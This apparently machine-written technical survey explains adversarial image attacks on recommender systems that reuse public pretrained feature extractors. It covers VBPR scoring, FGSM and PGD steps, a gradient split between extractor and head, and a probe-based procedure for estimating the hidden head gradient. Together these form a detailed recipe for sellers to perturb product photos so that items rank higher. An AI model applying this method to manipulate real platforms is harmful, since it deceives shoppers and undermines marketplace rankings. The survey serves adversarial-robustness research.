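# White-box gradient attacks on recommender systems built from known pretrained components

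## Recommenders that reuse pretrained feature extractors, and what an attacker can know

A recommender system ranks the items in a catalogue, such as shoes on a shopping site or clips in a video feed, separately for each user. The classical approach, collaborative filtering, learns only from behaviour. It assumes that people who liked the same things before will continue to do so, and predicts one person's taste from the clicks and purchases of others. It has no data on an item that nobody has clicked on yet (a cold item), so many systems also use the item's content, such as its photographs, title or video frames. They usually pass the images through a neural network that someone else has already trained on a large general collection of pictures, and train only a small model on its output.

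Reusing a pretrained network gives manipulators an opportunity. The people who supply an item's picture often profit when the item ranks high, and the network that processes the picture can often be downloaded for free. An attacker can run the same network on their own machine, compute how its output responds to each pixel, and search for a change that raises the item's score but that shoppers will overlook. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2020), in *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems*, write it as $x^{adv} = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original and $\delta$ is a small, deliberately chosen perturbation. How well the attack works depends on what else the attacker knows about the system.

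### From an image to a score

He and McAuley (2015), in *VBPR*, set out a model that attack papers still use as a test target in 2026. The name stands for visual Bayesian personalized ranking. Its first part is a feature extractor, a fixed network that turns the item's image $p_i$ into a vector $f(p_i)$. He and McAuley took an image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, pretrained on 1.2 million pictures from the ImageNet collection, and read off the output of the second fully connected layer: 4,096 numbers per image. The second part, the recommender head, holds everything that the platform learns from its own data. Together they give user $u$'s score for item $i$:

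$$s_{u,i} = \alpha + \beta_u + \beta_i + \gamma_u^{\top}\gamma_i + \theta_u^{\top} E f(p_i) + \beta'^{\top} f(p_i)$$

- $\alpha$ is a constant, $\beta_u$ reflects how high user $u$'s scores run in general, and $\beta_i$ how well item $i$ does with everybody.
- $\gamma_u^{\top}\gamma_i$ is the collaborative part. User and item each have a short vector learned from past behaviour, and the inner product measures how well the two match.
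- $\theta_u^{\top} E f(p_i)$ is the visual match. The learned matrix $E$ projects the 4,096 features down to about 20 visual dimensions, and the user vector $\theta_u$ holds the user's taste along each of them.
- $\beta'^{\top} f(p_i)$ is a visual bias, the part of an image's appeal that is the same for all users.

Training takes a user, an item they chose and an item they did not, and adjusts the head so that the chosen item scores higher. The terms $\alpha$ and $\beta_u$ are the same for both items, so they cancel in the comparison and do not affect the order of a user's list.

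The image enters only through the last two terms. For an established item, the score also depends on what the system has learned from behaviour. For a cold item, $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ contain nothing learned, so only the image terms provide useful information about the item. All items share the same $E$, so a new item needs no visual parameters of its own. He and McAuley measured the effect of adding images on Amazon women's clothing using AUC, the share of comparisons in which the model scores an item the user chose above one the user did not. Guessing yields 0.5. On items with little feedback, the same model without images reached 0.53 and VBPR reached 0.68. Over all items, the gain was smaller, from 0.70 to 0.78.

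Two later papers vary the details but keep the division between a fixed public extractor and a small private head. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, omit the visual bias from the VBPR score, the only term through which an image can raise an item's score equally for all users. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, use a newer image classifier, a 50-layer ResNet with 2,048 features.

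### Why platforms reuse public extractors, and who supplies the pictures

Airbnb reuses a pretrained feature extractor largely to save computation. *OptiCover* (Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system for picking each listing's cover from the photos the host has uploaded. Airbnb holds nearly a billion such photos, and a separately fine-tuned network for every task would have to process all of them. Instead, one frozen copy of SigLIP-2, a public model trained to match pictures with text, produces a single vector of 1,152 numbers per photo. Small heads then use that vector to detect watermarks, faces and room types and to predict clicks. More than 90% of the photos have no engagement data, so a method that needed clicks for each photo would not work. A manipulated photo might be chosen as the cover, but OptiCover cannot change the order of listings.

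Airbnb's search ranking is closer to the systems that attack papers study. *BiListing* (Guy, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that passes up to 64 host-uploaded photos per listing through a frozen CLIP photo encoder (CLIP is an earlier model of the same kind as SigLIP). A trained network merges the results, and the pipeline supplies 40 numbers per listing to the company's core search ranking model. The text encoder came from a public checkpoint that the paper names, laion/CLIP-ViT-H-14-laion2B-s32B-b79K. The photo encoder also came from a pretrained CLIP checkpoint, and an attacker would naturally guess that it was the same one. Even if that guess were correct, the platform's photo vectors would differ slightly from the ones an attacker would compute, because the pipeline stores them in compressed form, with a mean error of 9.9%.

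A platform's deployed weights may also differ from those of the public model it names. In *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models*, Yada, Akiyama and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned google/siglip-base-patch16-256-multilingual on a million image–title pairs from Mercari, a Japanese marketplace where private sellers list mostly unique and second-hand goods. The public weights therefore only approximate the deployed ones. In a live test, the new encoder raised clicks on visually similar items by 50% over its predecessor, a MobileNetV2 network pretrained on ImageNet. The two encoders differ in both network and fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much performance a platform would lose by using a good public model unchanged.

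This kind of reuse gives outsiders an opening only where they supply the images. In *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) add frozen CLIP vectors to the model that chooses artwork for each member. Like Airbnb, they value having a usable vector for a new image from its first day. But Netflix maintains its own stock of artwork, which marketplaces mostly cannot do. Cohen and colleagues point out that catalogues run to millions of items and photographing them all would be impractical, so Amazon lets sellers upload product photos and YouTube lets creators upload thumbnails.

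Liu and Larson add a reason for an attacker to target items in the cold phase. A platform could prevent later tampering by forbidding sellers to change a picture once the item has interactions, but it cannot forbid the first picture. Every item starts cold, and on a marketplace of one-off goods most items never get far beyond that stage. Short-video platforms are in a similar position, since they rank new uploads before anyone has watched them.

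### Gradients and perturbation budgets

The gradient of a score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input value. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes as that value increases. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and backpropagation computes all their derivatives in one backward pass through the network, applying the chain rule layer by layer. Engineers use backpropagation in training to adjust the network's parameters and reduce its error, but an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses it to adjust the image in the direction that increases the score.

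To keep the change inconspicuous, the attacker chooses how to measure the size of the perturbation $\delta$ and caps it at a budget $\varepsilon$. The L2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_n \delta_n^2}$. The L∞ norm is its largest absolute entry, $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_n \lvert\delta_n\rvert$. An L2 budget permits a large change at a few pixels if the rest are unchanged, while an L∞ budget lets every pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$.

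Under an L∞ budget the best single step is easy to find. If the score were exactly linear in the pixels, each pixel could contribute independently, and the attacker would push every one of them the full distance $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$p' = p + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_p s)$$

The predicted gain is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Because that sum has 150,528 terms, changes too small to notice can add up to a large shift in the score.

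Real networks are not linear, and the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide some distance away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $a$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$p^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(p^{t} + a \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_p s(p^{t}))\big)$$

Here $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ moves any pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. (The procedure keeps the same name when it climbs the gradient to raise a score.) Cohen and colleagues repeat the step without the projection and limit the number of steps instead. They allow 20 steps of at most one unit each on the usual 0–255 colour scale, so no pixel changes by more than 20 units.

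Some papers apply the same formulas to the feature vector rather than the pixels. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) do this in *Band Together* for image and text features together, to train a recommender that is more robust against the worst case they can construct. This assumes an attacker with more power than a dishonest seller has. A seller can upload a picture but cannot write to the platform's feature database, and there may be no inconspicuous picture that produces a given nearby vector. Feature and pixel budgets are not comparable, even when papers use $\varepsilon$ for both.

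### Changing the item or corrupting the training data

These attacks happen after the platform has trained its model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls them evasion attacks, in which the attacker controls the input to a deployed model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker controls part of the training data and so changes the model itself.

Poisoning has the longer history in recommender research, where it is mostly called shilling. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the attacker registers fake users who give the target item top ratings and also rate filler items to look like ordinary customers. Once the platform trains on these profiles, it recommends the target to real people. Manipulated pictures or descriptions can poison the training set in the same way.

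Sources disagree about how well fake users work for cold items. Cohen and colleagues write that shilling can be highly effective there, whereas Liu and Larson cite a poisoning method whose inventors found it weaker on cold items. The two statements may concern different recommender designs. Fake ratings give an item a history, which influences a system that learns from histories. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) considers platforms that score a new upload from its content alone, where the attacker has no interactions to corrupt.

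The boundary between evasion and poisoning is less clear in practice than in the definitions. A perturbed image that stays online will eventually be used in training. Evasion attacks can also involve fake accounts. Cohen and colleagues' attacker registers a few to observe how the system ranks the item.

### Three levels of knowledge

Evasion attacks differ mainly in what the attacker has to know beforehand.

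| Level | Extractor | Head | Scores | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full white-box | Parameters known | Parameters known | Computable for any image | All user vectors known |
| Grey-box | Parameters known | Unknown | Visible, visible only as ranks, or hidden | From nothing to the histories of chosen users |
| Opaque black-box | Unknown | Unknown | At most the system's outputs | From nothing to the histories of chosen users |

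Hardly anyone considers the top row realistic for an outside seller. Cohen et al. and Liu and Larson both include it as an upper bound on the damage, and Liu and Larson assign it to an insider at the platform. Published checkpoint names make the middle row plausible, and that row covers a wide range of attacker knowledge. An attacker who knows a particular person's purchase history can register an account with the same history and watch how the item ranks for it. One who knows only that a group of customers all bought a certain shoe can create an account with that single purchase. Liu and Larson's medium-level attacker sees no scores and knows only the extractor and one item that sells well.

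The labels in the literature do not match these rows, and "black-box" matches worst. Cohen and colleagues use it in their title for an attack that backpropagates through a known extractor, which belongs in the grey-box row. Wang and colleagues use it for an attacker who cannot see inside any part of the model but can query the scores of sample users, which they concede real creators can rarely do. That attack belongs in the opaque row, although the attacker sees unusually informative outputs. Cheng and colleagues, writing about poisoning, call an attack grey-box when the attacker knows which recommendation algorithm the platform runs but none of its parameters, so the attacker might not know the extractor's weights. A success rate for a "black-box attack" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parts of the system the attacker could read.

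### Measuring success

The common yardstick is the hit rate. Let $S$ be the set of user–item pairs under attack, and let $H^{k}_{u,i}$ be 1 if item $i$ appears among the top $k$ recommendations for user $u$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{HR@}k = \frac{1}{\lvert S \rvert} \sum_{(u,i) \in S} H^{k}_{u,i}$$

If an attacker targets 100 user-item pairs and the item reaches the user's top 20 in half of them, HR@20 is 0.5. Before an attack, HR@20 is normally close to zero. In Cohen and colleagues' clothing catalogue of 455,412 items, a randomly placed item would reach a given user's top 20 about once in 23,000 tries.

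The hit rate ignores changes in rank below position $k$. As a crude baseline, Cohen and colleagues replaced the target's picture with that of the most popular item in its category. The target climbed thousands of places on average, but the hit rate stayed near zero. Results also depend on which items the target competes with. Cohen and colleagues rank it against the whole catalogue, whereas Liu and Larson insert it into a short list that a first-stage recommender has already selected for the user. The short list has far fewer competitors, but nearly all of them are relevant, so equal hit rates in the two set-ups need not mean equally strong attacks.

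## Computing the score gradient through a known extractor

In a full white-box attack, the attacker can compute the score gradient exactly. The calculation also matters to attackers with less access, because the gradient has two factors, one of which depends only on the public extractor.

### Splitting the gradient at the feature vector

Let $N$ be the number of pixel values in the image and $K$ the number of features. For a 224 by 224 colour image and a 50-layer ResNet, $N$ is 150,528 and $K$ is 2,048. The image $p$ affects the score $s$ only through the feature vector $f(p)$. If the attacker raises pixel value $p_n$ slightly, each feature $f_k$ moves at the rate $\partial f_k/\partial p_n$, and each unit of movement in $f_k$ changes the score by $\partial s/\partial f_k$. Adding up the contributions of all the features gives the chain rule:

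$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial p_n} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial s}{\partial f_k}\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial p_n}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial p} = g\,J$$

The row vector $g$ holds the $K$ derivatives of the score with respect to the features. It comes from the head, so it reflects what the platform has learned from its own users, and outsiders cannot read it. The Jacobian matrix $J$ comes from the extractor and has one row per feature and one column per pixel value. Anyone who has downloaded the extractor can compute $J$ for any picture without contacting the platform.

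An attacker who has only $J$ knows how each pixel affects each feature, but not how each feature affects a given user's score. Those missing feature derivatives are 2,048 numbers, whereas an attacker who knows neither part has to find 150,528 pixel derivatives. An attacker who estimates the gradient from queries would therefore rather estimate it for the features than for the pixels.

### A two-pixel example

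Suppose an image has two pixels, the extractor turns them into three features, and for one user the two factors are

$$g = (2,\,-1,\,1), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pixel gradient is the sum of the rows of $J$, weighted by the entries of $g$:

$$gJ = 2\,(1,0) - 1\,(1,1) + 1\,(0,-1) = (1,\,-2)$$

Raising the first pixel increases the score at rate 1, and raising the second lowers it at rate 2, so the sign step is $(+,-)$. With a step size of 0.01, the attacker brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by 0.01 each, for a predicted gain of $0.01 \times (1 + 2) = 0.03$. Following the change through the features gives the same answer. The first feature rises by 0.01, the second is unchanged because the two pixel changes cancel, and the third rises by 0.01, so the score rises by $2 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.01 = 0.03$.

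Now suppose the attacker knows $J$ but has to guess $g$. The guess $(1,0,1)$ gives a pixel gradient of $(1,-1)$, which has the correct signs, so the attacker takes the same step and gains the full 0.03. A rough guess can therefore work as well as the exact $g$. The guess $(1,1,1)$ gives $(2,0)$, so the attacker leaves the second pixel unchanged and gains only 0.01. The guess $(0,1,0)$ gives $(1,1)$, and the resulting step lowers the score by 0.01.

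### One backward pass instead of the whole Jacobian

For a real image and a 50-layer ResNet, $J$ has about 308 million entries. Writing it out would take one backward pass per feature, 2,048 in all, by the general count in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024). The attacker needs only the product $gJ$, and there is a much cheaper way to get it. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the trick: treat the entries of $g$ as fixed weights, form the single number

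$$\bar{s}(p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k f_k(p)$$

and differentiate that. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is exactly $gJ$.

The backward pass saves computation through its order of multiplication. An extractor with $L$ layers has the Jacobian $J = J_L J_{L-1} \cdots J_1$, where $J_1$ belongs to the layer nearest the pixels. The backward pass starts with $g$ and multiplies from the left, first computing $gJ_L$, then $(gJ_L)J_{L-1}$, and so on. Every intermediate result is a single vector, the gradient of the score with respect to the values at that depth, so the computer never has to multiply two of the large matrices together.

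According to the textbook, computing a gradient takes about 4 to 5 times as much computation as evaluating the function once. In *Gradients without Backpropagation*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022) give a typical range of 5 to 10 times and stress that it depends heavily on the program. An ordinary computer can handle either amount. The main added requirement is memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass. An attacker without backpropagation could slightly change one pixel value at a time and measure the score, but a single gradient would take 150,529 evaluations, and each derivative would be only approximate.

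An attacker with full white-box access does not have to separate the two factors. They run the backward pass from the score through the head and the extractor to the pixels. A grey-box attacker starts the backward pass at the feature vector, using whatever estimate of $g$ they have, and the computation from there to the pixels is the same.

### What the head contributes

In VBPR, the standard test model, the image enters the score through the visual match $\theta_u^{\top} E f$ and the visual bias $\beta'^{\top} f$. Written out in components, the visual match is $\sum_d \sum_k \theta_{u,d}\, E_{dk} f_k$, and its derivative with respect to $f_k$ is $\sum_d \theta_{u,d}\, E_{dk}$. The other terms in the score do not contain $f$ and drop out. Written as a column, the head's share of the gradient is

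$$g_u^{\top} = E^{\top}\theta_u + \beta'$$

and simply $E^{\top}\theta_u$ in versions without the visual bias.

The right-hand side contains neither the image nor the item, so for a given user $g_u$ is the same at every step of an attack and for every item in the catalogue. An attacker who has learned it once can use it to promote any item to that user. The score change is exactly $g_u\,(f(p') - f(p))$, however large the change in the features, so the gradient at the pixels shifts during the attack only because the extractor is nonlinear. The sign step ignores the overall scale of the gradient, so the attacker needs only the direction of $g_u$ from the head.

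Other linear heads have similar gradients. Sherlock, a successor to VBPR, learns a separate matrix $E$ for each product category. Its gradient depends on the item's category but still not on the picture.

Newer heads are often nonlinear. One of the rankers that Wang and colleagues test passes the extractor's features through a two-layer network, scales the output $m$ to unit length, $z = m/\lVert m \rVert$, and takes the inner product with a user vector $h$, so that $s = h^{\top}z$. Differentiating this gives

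$$g = \frac{1}{\lVert m \rVert}\,(h - s\,z)^{\top} J_m$$

where $J_m$ is the Jacobian of the two-layer network at the current features. Here $m$, $z$, $s$ and $J_m$ all depend on the image, so $g$ does too. With full access this hardly matters, since each backward pass recomputes $g$ anyway. It matters more to an attacker who has to estimate $g$ from the system's outputs. Under VBPR one good estimate would serve for the whole attack, but with a nonlinear head it goes out of date as the image changes.

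### Promoting an item to many users

The user vector $\theta_u$ makes it harder to promote an item to many people than to one, because the visual bias $\beta'$ is the only part of $g_u$ that is the same for every user. Cohen and colleagues attacked the general population, which they represented with 200 mock users, each with one randomly chosen item in their history. They took a step for each user in turn, but the method failed because a step that raised the item's score for one user lowered it for many others.

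They fixed this by no longer trying to reach most users. Before each step, they ranked the mock users by the target item's current score and took the step for the user a quarter of the way down the list, the best of five settings they tried. The attack then works on people who already lean towards the item. Even with white-box access, it reached a much smaller share of its audience than attacks on single known users did. An attack on a segment of customers who had all bought one particular item fell in between.

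Xian and colleagues build a similar preference into the objective. Their worst-case attacker, who also has full white-box access, maximises the average over users of $\sigma(s_{u,i} - s_{u,K})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s_{u,K}$ is the score of the last item in the user's list (here $K$ is the list length, not the number of features). By the chain rule, each user's $g_u$ enters the total gradient with weight $\sigma'(s_{u,i} - s_{u,K})$. This weight peaks when the item is right at the edge of the user's list and shrinks towards zero when its score is far above or below that point, so users with a large score gap in either direction barely influence the step.

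### Twenty small steps

For a single user, the attack repeats the sign step without a projection and recomputes $gJ$ at the current image each time. The sign rule comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced FGSM and argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for such a fast step to work. Cohen and colleagues used the gradient's signs rather than its raw values because the attack converged faster that way in their preliminary experiments. Steps of at most one unit on the 0–255 colour scale also worked better than larger ones.

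An implementation also has to keep pixel values inside the legal range, usually by clipping, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. Clipping restricts the attacker on product photos with a white background, where values already at 255 can only decrease.

To decide when to stop, Cohen and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. For patches $x$ and $y$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, its usual form is

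$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

with small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ that prevent division by zero. The average index was 0.965 after 10 steps, 0.942 after 20 and 0.914 after 30. Beyond 20 steps, the solid backgrounds of the product photos began to show an unnatural texture that might give the attack away, so Cohen and colleagues set the limit at 20.

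The formula shows why noise is hardest to hide in plain backgrounds. In a perfectly flat patch, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_{xy}$ are zero, so the second factor reduces to $c_2/(\sigma_y^2 + c_2)$, which falls as soon as the attack adds any variation. A patterned fabric hides the same noise much better. Still, 20 is a judgement about what looks acceptable. Cohen and colleagues report no test of whether shoppers or moderators notice the change, and an attacker less concerned about detection could alter the image more.

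### How often the white-box attack succeeds

The experiments used two Amazon catalogues. Clothing (which includes shoes and jewellery) has 127,055 users, 455,412 items and about 1.04 million interactions. Electronics has 176,607 users, 224,852 items and about 1.55 million interactions. The features for both came from the second-to-last layer of the 50-layer ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues trained two heads on these features, VBPR and a related model called DeepStyle, which also takes the item's category into account.

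They chose the two catalogues partly because images help much more in one than in the other. Adding images raises the AUC from 0.64 to 0.79 on Clothing (a relative gain of 23%) and from 0.83 to 0.85 on Electronics (2%). For each combination of catalogue and head, they then drew 100 random user–item pairs and ran the attack for 20 steps on each.

| Catalogue | Head | HR@1 | HR@10 | HR@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
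| Clothing | VBPR | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Clothing | DeepStyle | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Electronics | VBPR | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Electronics | DeepStyle | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

On Clothing with VBPR, a randomly chosen item reached the user's top 20 in 91 of 100 cases and ranked first in 79. The attacker uploads only the finished picture and needs no fake accounts or queries. With 100 pairs per row, the margin of error is roughly 6 to 10 percentage points, so the differences between the two heads mean little, but the gap between the two catalogues under VBPR is too large to be chance.

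The Electronics result is more surprising because images add almost nothing to accuracy there, yet the attack put a random item into the top 20 in 60 of 100 cases under VBPR. A randomly placed item would get there about once in 11,000 tries. AUC measures how much ordinary photographs help to rank ordinary items, while the attack depends on how strongly the score responds to the image features and how far small pixel changes can move those features. The likeliest explanation seems to be that the head gives real weight to images even though past behaviour already carries most of the same information, so the visual terms add little accuracy but still respond to a manipulated picture. Cohen and colleagues did not test this. A platform may still be vulnerable to image attacks even if images contribute little to its accuracy.

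Cohen and colleagues also tried two simpler manipulations. They replaced the target item's photo with that of the category's most popular item, and they blended the popular photo faintly into the target's, $p + \epsilon\, p_{pop}$, with $\epsilon$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Both left the hit rate equally close to zero. At the strongest setting, blending can change a pixel by up to 25 units, more than the 20 that the gradient attack allows, so it did not fail because its changes were too small. The gradient attack coordinates thousands of small changes so that they all push the score in the same direction, which blending does not do.

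These baselines are fairly weak, however. The most popular item's photo appeals to buyers in general and may not suit the user under attack. A white-box attacker could search the catalogue for the photo with the highest value of $g_u f$, which is the best natural picture for that user under VBPR. Cohen and colleagues did not include that comparison, so their experiment does not show how much of the white-box success requires adversarial noise and how much a well-chosen natural photo could achieve.

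### What the derivation takes for granted

Cohen and colleagues assume only that the score is a differentiable function of the image. Many common extractors do not strictly satisfy this assumption because they use the function $\max(0, x)$ between layers, which has a kink at zero. The attack still works because software assigns a derivative there. A head made of decision trees is a more serious obstacle. Its output is constant except at sudden jumps, so $g$ is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction in which to change the image.

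The attacker also has to prepare the image exactly as the platform does. PyTorch is the open-source library that distributes ResNet-50 and many other models, and its documentation says there is no standard way to preprocess images for them. For the original ResNet-50 weights, PyTorch resizes the image to 256 pixels, crops the central 224 by 224, rescales the values and normalises each colour channel. For a compressed version of a newer set of weights, it resizes to 232 pixels instead. On a square photo, the first recipe discards the outer 23% of the area and the second only 7%. Noise in the discarded border has no effect, and the rest of the perturbation reaches the network at a slightly different scale under each recipe.

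The effect of such a mismatch depends on the pipeline. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker the exact recognition network and changed only the image preprocessing. When the system cropped faces with a different detector from the attacker's, the success rate fell by as much as 78%. The interpolation method used to shrink the image made little difference. Face detectors can crop quite different regions, so a retailer's fixed resize and crop would probably reduce an attack's success by less. Croft and colleagues partly remedied the problem by optimising the noise over several crops and resizing methods at once, which improved the attacks' success under unfamiliar preprocessing by up to 27%.

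Finally, the attacker needs the platform's exact weights, not just the architecture. Two training runs of ResNet-50 both produce 2,048 features, but nothing makes feature 17 in one respond to the same patterns as feature 17 in the other. Multiplying a correct $g$ by the wrong network's Jacobian can therefore give a useless direction. Fine-tuning a public model, as Mercari did, creates a milder version of this problem, because the weights start out identical to the public ones and then change during training.

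## Estimating the hidden part of the gradient from scores and rankings

A seller who has downloaded the extractor can compute its Jacobian $J$ but cannot directly compute the head's derivatives $g$. The seller can, however, change the item's picture and observe how the item's score or rank changes. Cohen and colleagues use this feedback in a grey-box attack, which they call black-box. At each step, the attack estimates $g$ from a few dozen trial pictures, then backpropagates the estimate through the extractor.

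### What a search over pixels costs

An attacker who does not know the extractor cannot tell how a trial picture changes the features, and can only relate the change in score to the change in pixels. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual estimator. It tries $m$ random pixel changes $u_i$, scaled by a small number $\mu$, and weights each by its effect on the score:

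$$\widehat{\nabla}_p s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s(p+\mu u_i)-s(p)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

Each trial measures the slope along one direction. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so 32 trials recover only about 0.02% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 1.6% in the 2,048 dimensions of the feature vector. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) shows that the number of random directions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the dimension.

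Cohen and colleagues justify their method by saying that pixel search takes tens of thousands of queries, even for efficient attacks. That figure is out of date for the easiest goal, making a classifier give any wrong answer. Javeri and colleagues ran the Square Attack against an ImageNet ResNet-50, letting each pixel change by 5% of its range. It fooled the network on 99.5% of images within 1,000 queries, and the successful attacks took 134 on average. The Square Attack tries random square patches of noise and keeps those that help, without estimating a gradient. Some images need far more queries than the average. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), the same attack on another network took a median of 31 queries and a mean of 221, but 2,779 on the hardest 5% of images.

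Attackers can also search a smaller space than pixel space. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adjust an image generator's compressed representation of the image. With 720 queries per image, they cut the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%.

Promoting an item is harder than causing just any error, because the item has to enter one user's top 20 out of hundreds of thousands. It is more like forcing a classifier to choose one particular class, which still takes thousands of queries. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) drew thin bars over roughly 2% of each picture and allowed 10,000 queries against a ResNet-50. They caused some error on 98.4% of images, with an average of 796 queries, but reached a preselected class on only 43.0%, with an average of 7,544. Both averages count each failure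 as 10,000 queries. Attacks that use only the predicted label do even worse. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on ImageNet, and the best one reached the chosen class on 40.2% of images within 5,000 queries, although it could change each pixel by a fifth of its range.

It therefore seems reasonable to guess that promoting an item on an opaque recommender takes thousands of queries. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments involved a recommender, and Cohen and colleagues did not run a pixel-space attack on theirs. Their results do not show how many queries an attacker saves by knowing the extractor.

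Some opaque attacks use other information instead of queries. *AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows neither the extractor nor the head but has some users' interaction histories. The attacker trains a separate model of those users' tastes, then uses an image generator to alter the target's picture to match them.

### Setting up the linear system

Even with the extractor, the attacker can edit only pixels, and every pixel affects all 2,048 features. Finding an image that changes only one feature is intractable, so it is impractical to estimate $g$ by raising one feature at a time and recording the change in score. The usual random estimators have the same problem because they require feature changes that follow a Gaussian distribution or come in symmetric pairs.

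Cohen and colleagues' method accepts whatever feature changes happen to occur. One step of the attack works like this:

1. Make $m$ copies of the current picture and shift every pixel in each copy by a random amount of at most $\delta$. These copies are the probes.
2. Run each probe through the downloaded extractor and subtract the current picture's features. The differences form the rows of a matrix $\Delta F$, with $m$ rows and 2,048 columns.
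3. Upload the probes one after another and record how much each changes the item's score for the target user. These changes form the vector $\Delta s$.
4. Solve $\Delta F\,x = \Delta s$. The solution $x$ is the estimate of $g$.
5. Backpropagate $x$ through the extractor, move each pixel by one unit in the direction of the resulting sign, and repeat from the new picture.

Berahas and colleagues analyse this kind of estimator under the name of linear interpolation. Its accuracy depends partly on the size of the probes. For the simplest version, which changes one of $K$ inputs at a time by an amount $h$, they prove

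$$\lVert \text{error} \rVert \le \frac{\sqrt{K}\,L\,h}{2} + \frac{2\sqrt{K}\,\epsilon}{h}$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in an observed value. Large probes suffer from curvature, while small ones disappear in the measurement error. With arbitrary directions there is a further factor that becomes large when some directions are almost combinations of the others.

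VBPR is an unusually easy target for this method because its score is linear in the features, so $L$ is zero and old probes remain valid throughout the attack. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless start again at each step. This is sensible when the attacker does not know what kind of head the platform uses, but against VBPR it wastes the information from earlier probes.

### Fewer probes than features

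To determine all 2,048 derivatives at each of 20 steps, an attacker would have to upload 40,960 probes. The main experiments use 32 per step. That leaves 32 equations for 2,048 unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions, and Cohen and colleagues take the one with the smallest L2 norm:

$$\hat{x} = \Delta F^{\top}(\Delta F\,\Delta F^{\top})^{-1}\Delta s$$

If the score is linear over the small range that the probes cover, then $\Delta s = \Delta F\,g^{\top}$. Substituting this gives

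$$\hat{x} = \Delta F^{\top}(\Delta F\,\Delta F^{\top})^{-1}\Delta F\,g^{\top}$$

The matrix in front of $g^{\top}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the sampled feature changes. Nakkiran (2019) points this out for linear regression in general in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. The estimate matches the true gradient along every direction the probes tried and is zero along all directions perpendicular to them. Its inner product with the true gradient equals its own squared length, so it cannot point downhill in feature space.

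The two-pixel example had $g = (2,-1,1)$ and a true pixel gradient of $(1,-2)$. Suppose one probe raises only the first feature by $h$ and another raises only the second by $h$. The score changes by $2h$ and $-h$, and the smallest solution is $(2,-1,0)$, where the last entry is zero because neither probe changed the third feature. Backpropagation turns this into $2\,(1,0) - 1\,(1,1) = (1,-1)$. The signs match the true gradient's, so the attacker takes the correct step.

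However, changing those two pixels cannot produce such tidy probes. Brightening the first pixel by $h$ raises the first two features together and lifts the score by $h$. From that probe alone, the smallest solution is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, which gives a pixel gradient of $(1,\tfrac12)$. The attacker would brighten both pixels, and the score would fall, even though the estimate points uphill in feature space. Adding a second probe that brightens the other pixel gives $(\tfrac43,-\tfrac13,\tfrac53)$, which still differs from $g$ but has exactly the right pixel gradient, $(1,-2)$. The remaining error does not affect the attack because it lies in a direction that no change to the picture can reach.

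Something similar probably helps with real photographs, because random pixel noise mostly moves the features that respond easily to pixels, and the attacker most needs the derivatives of those features.

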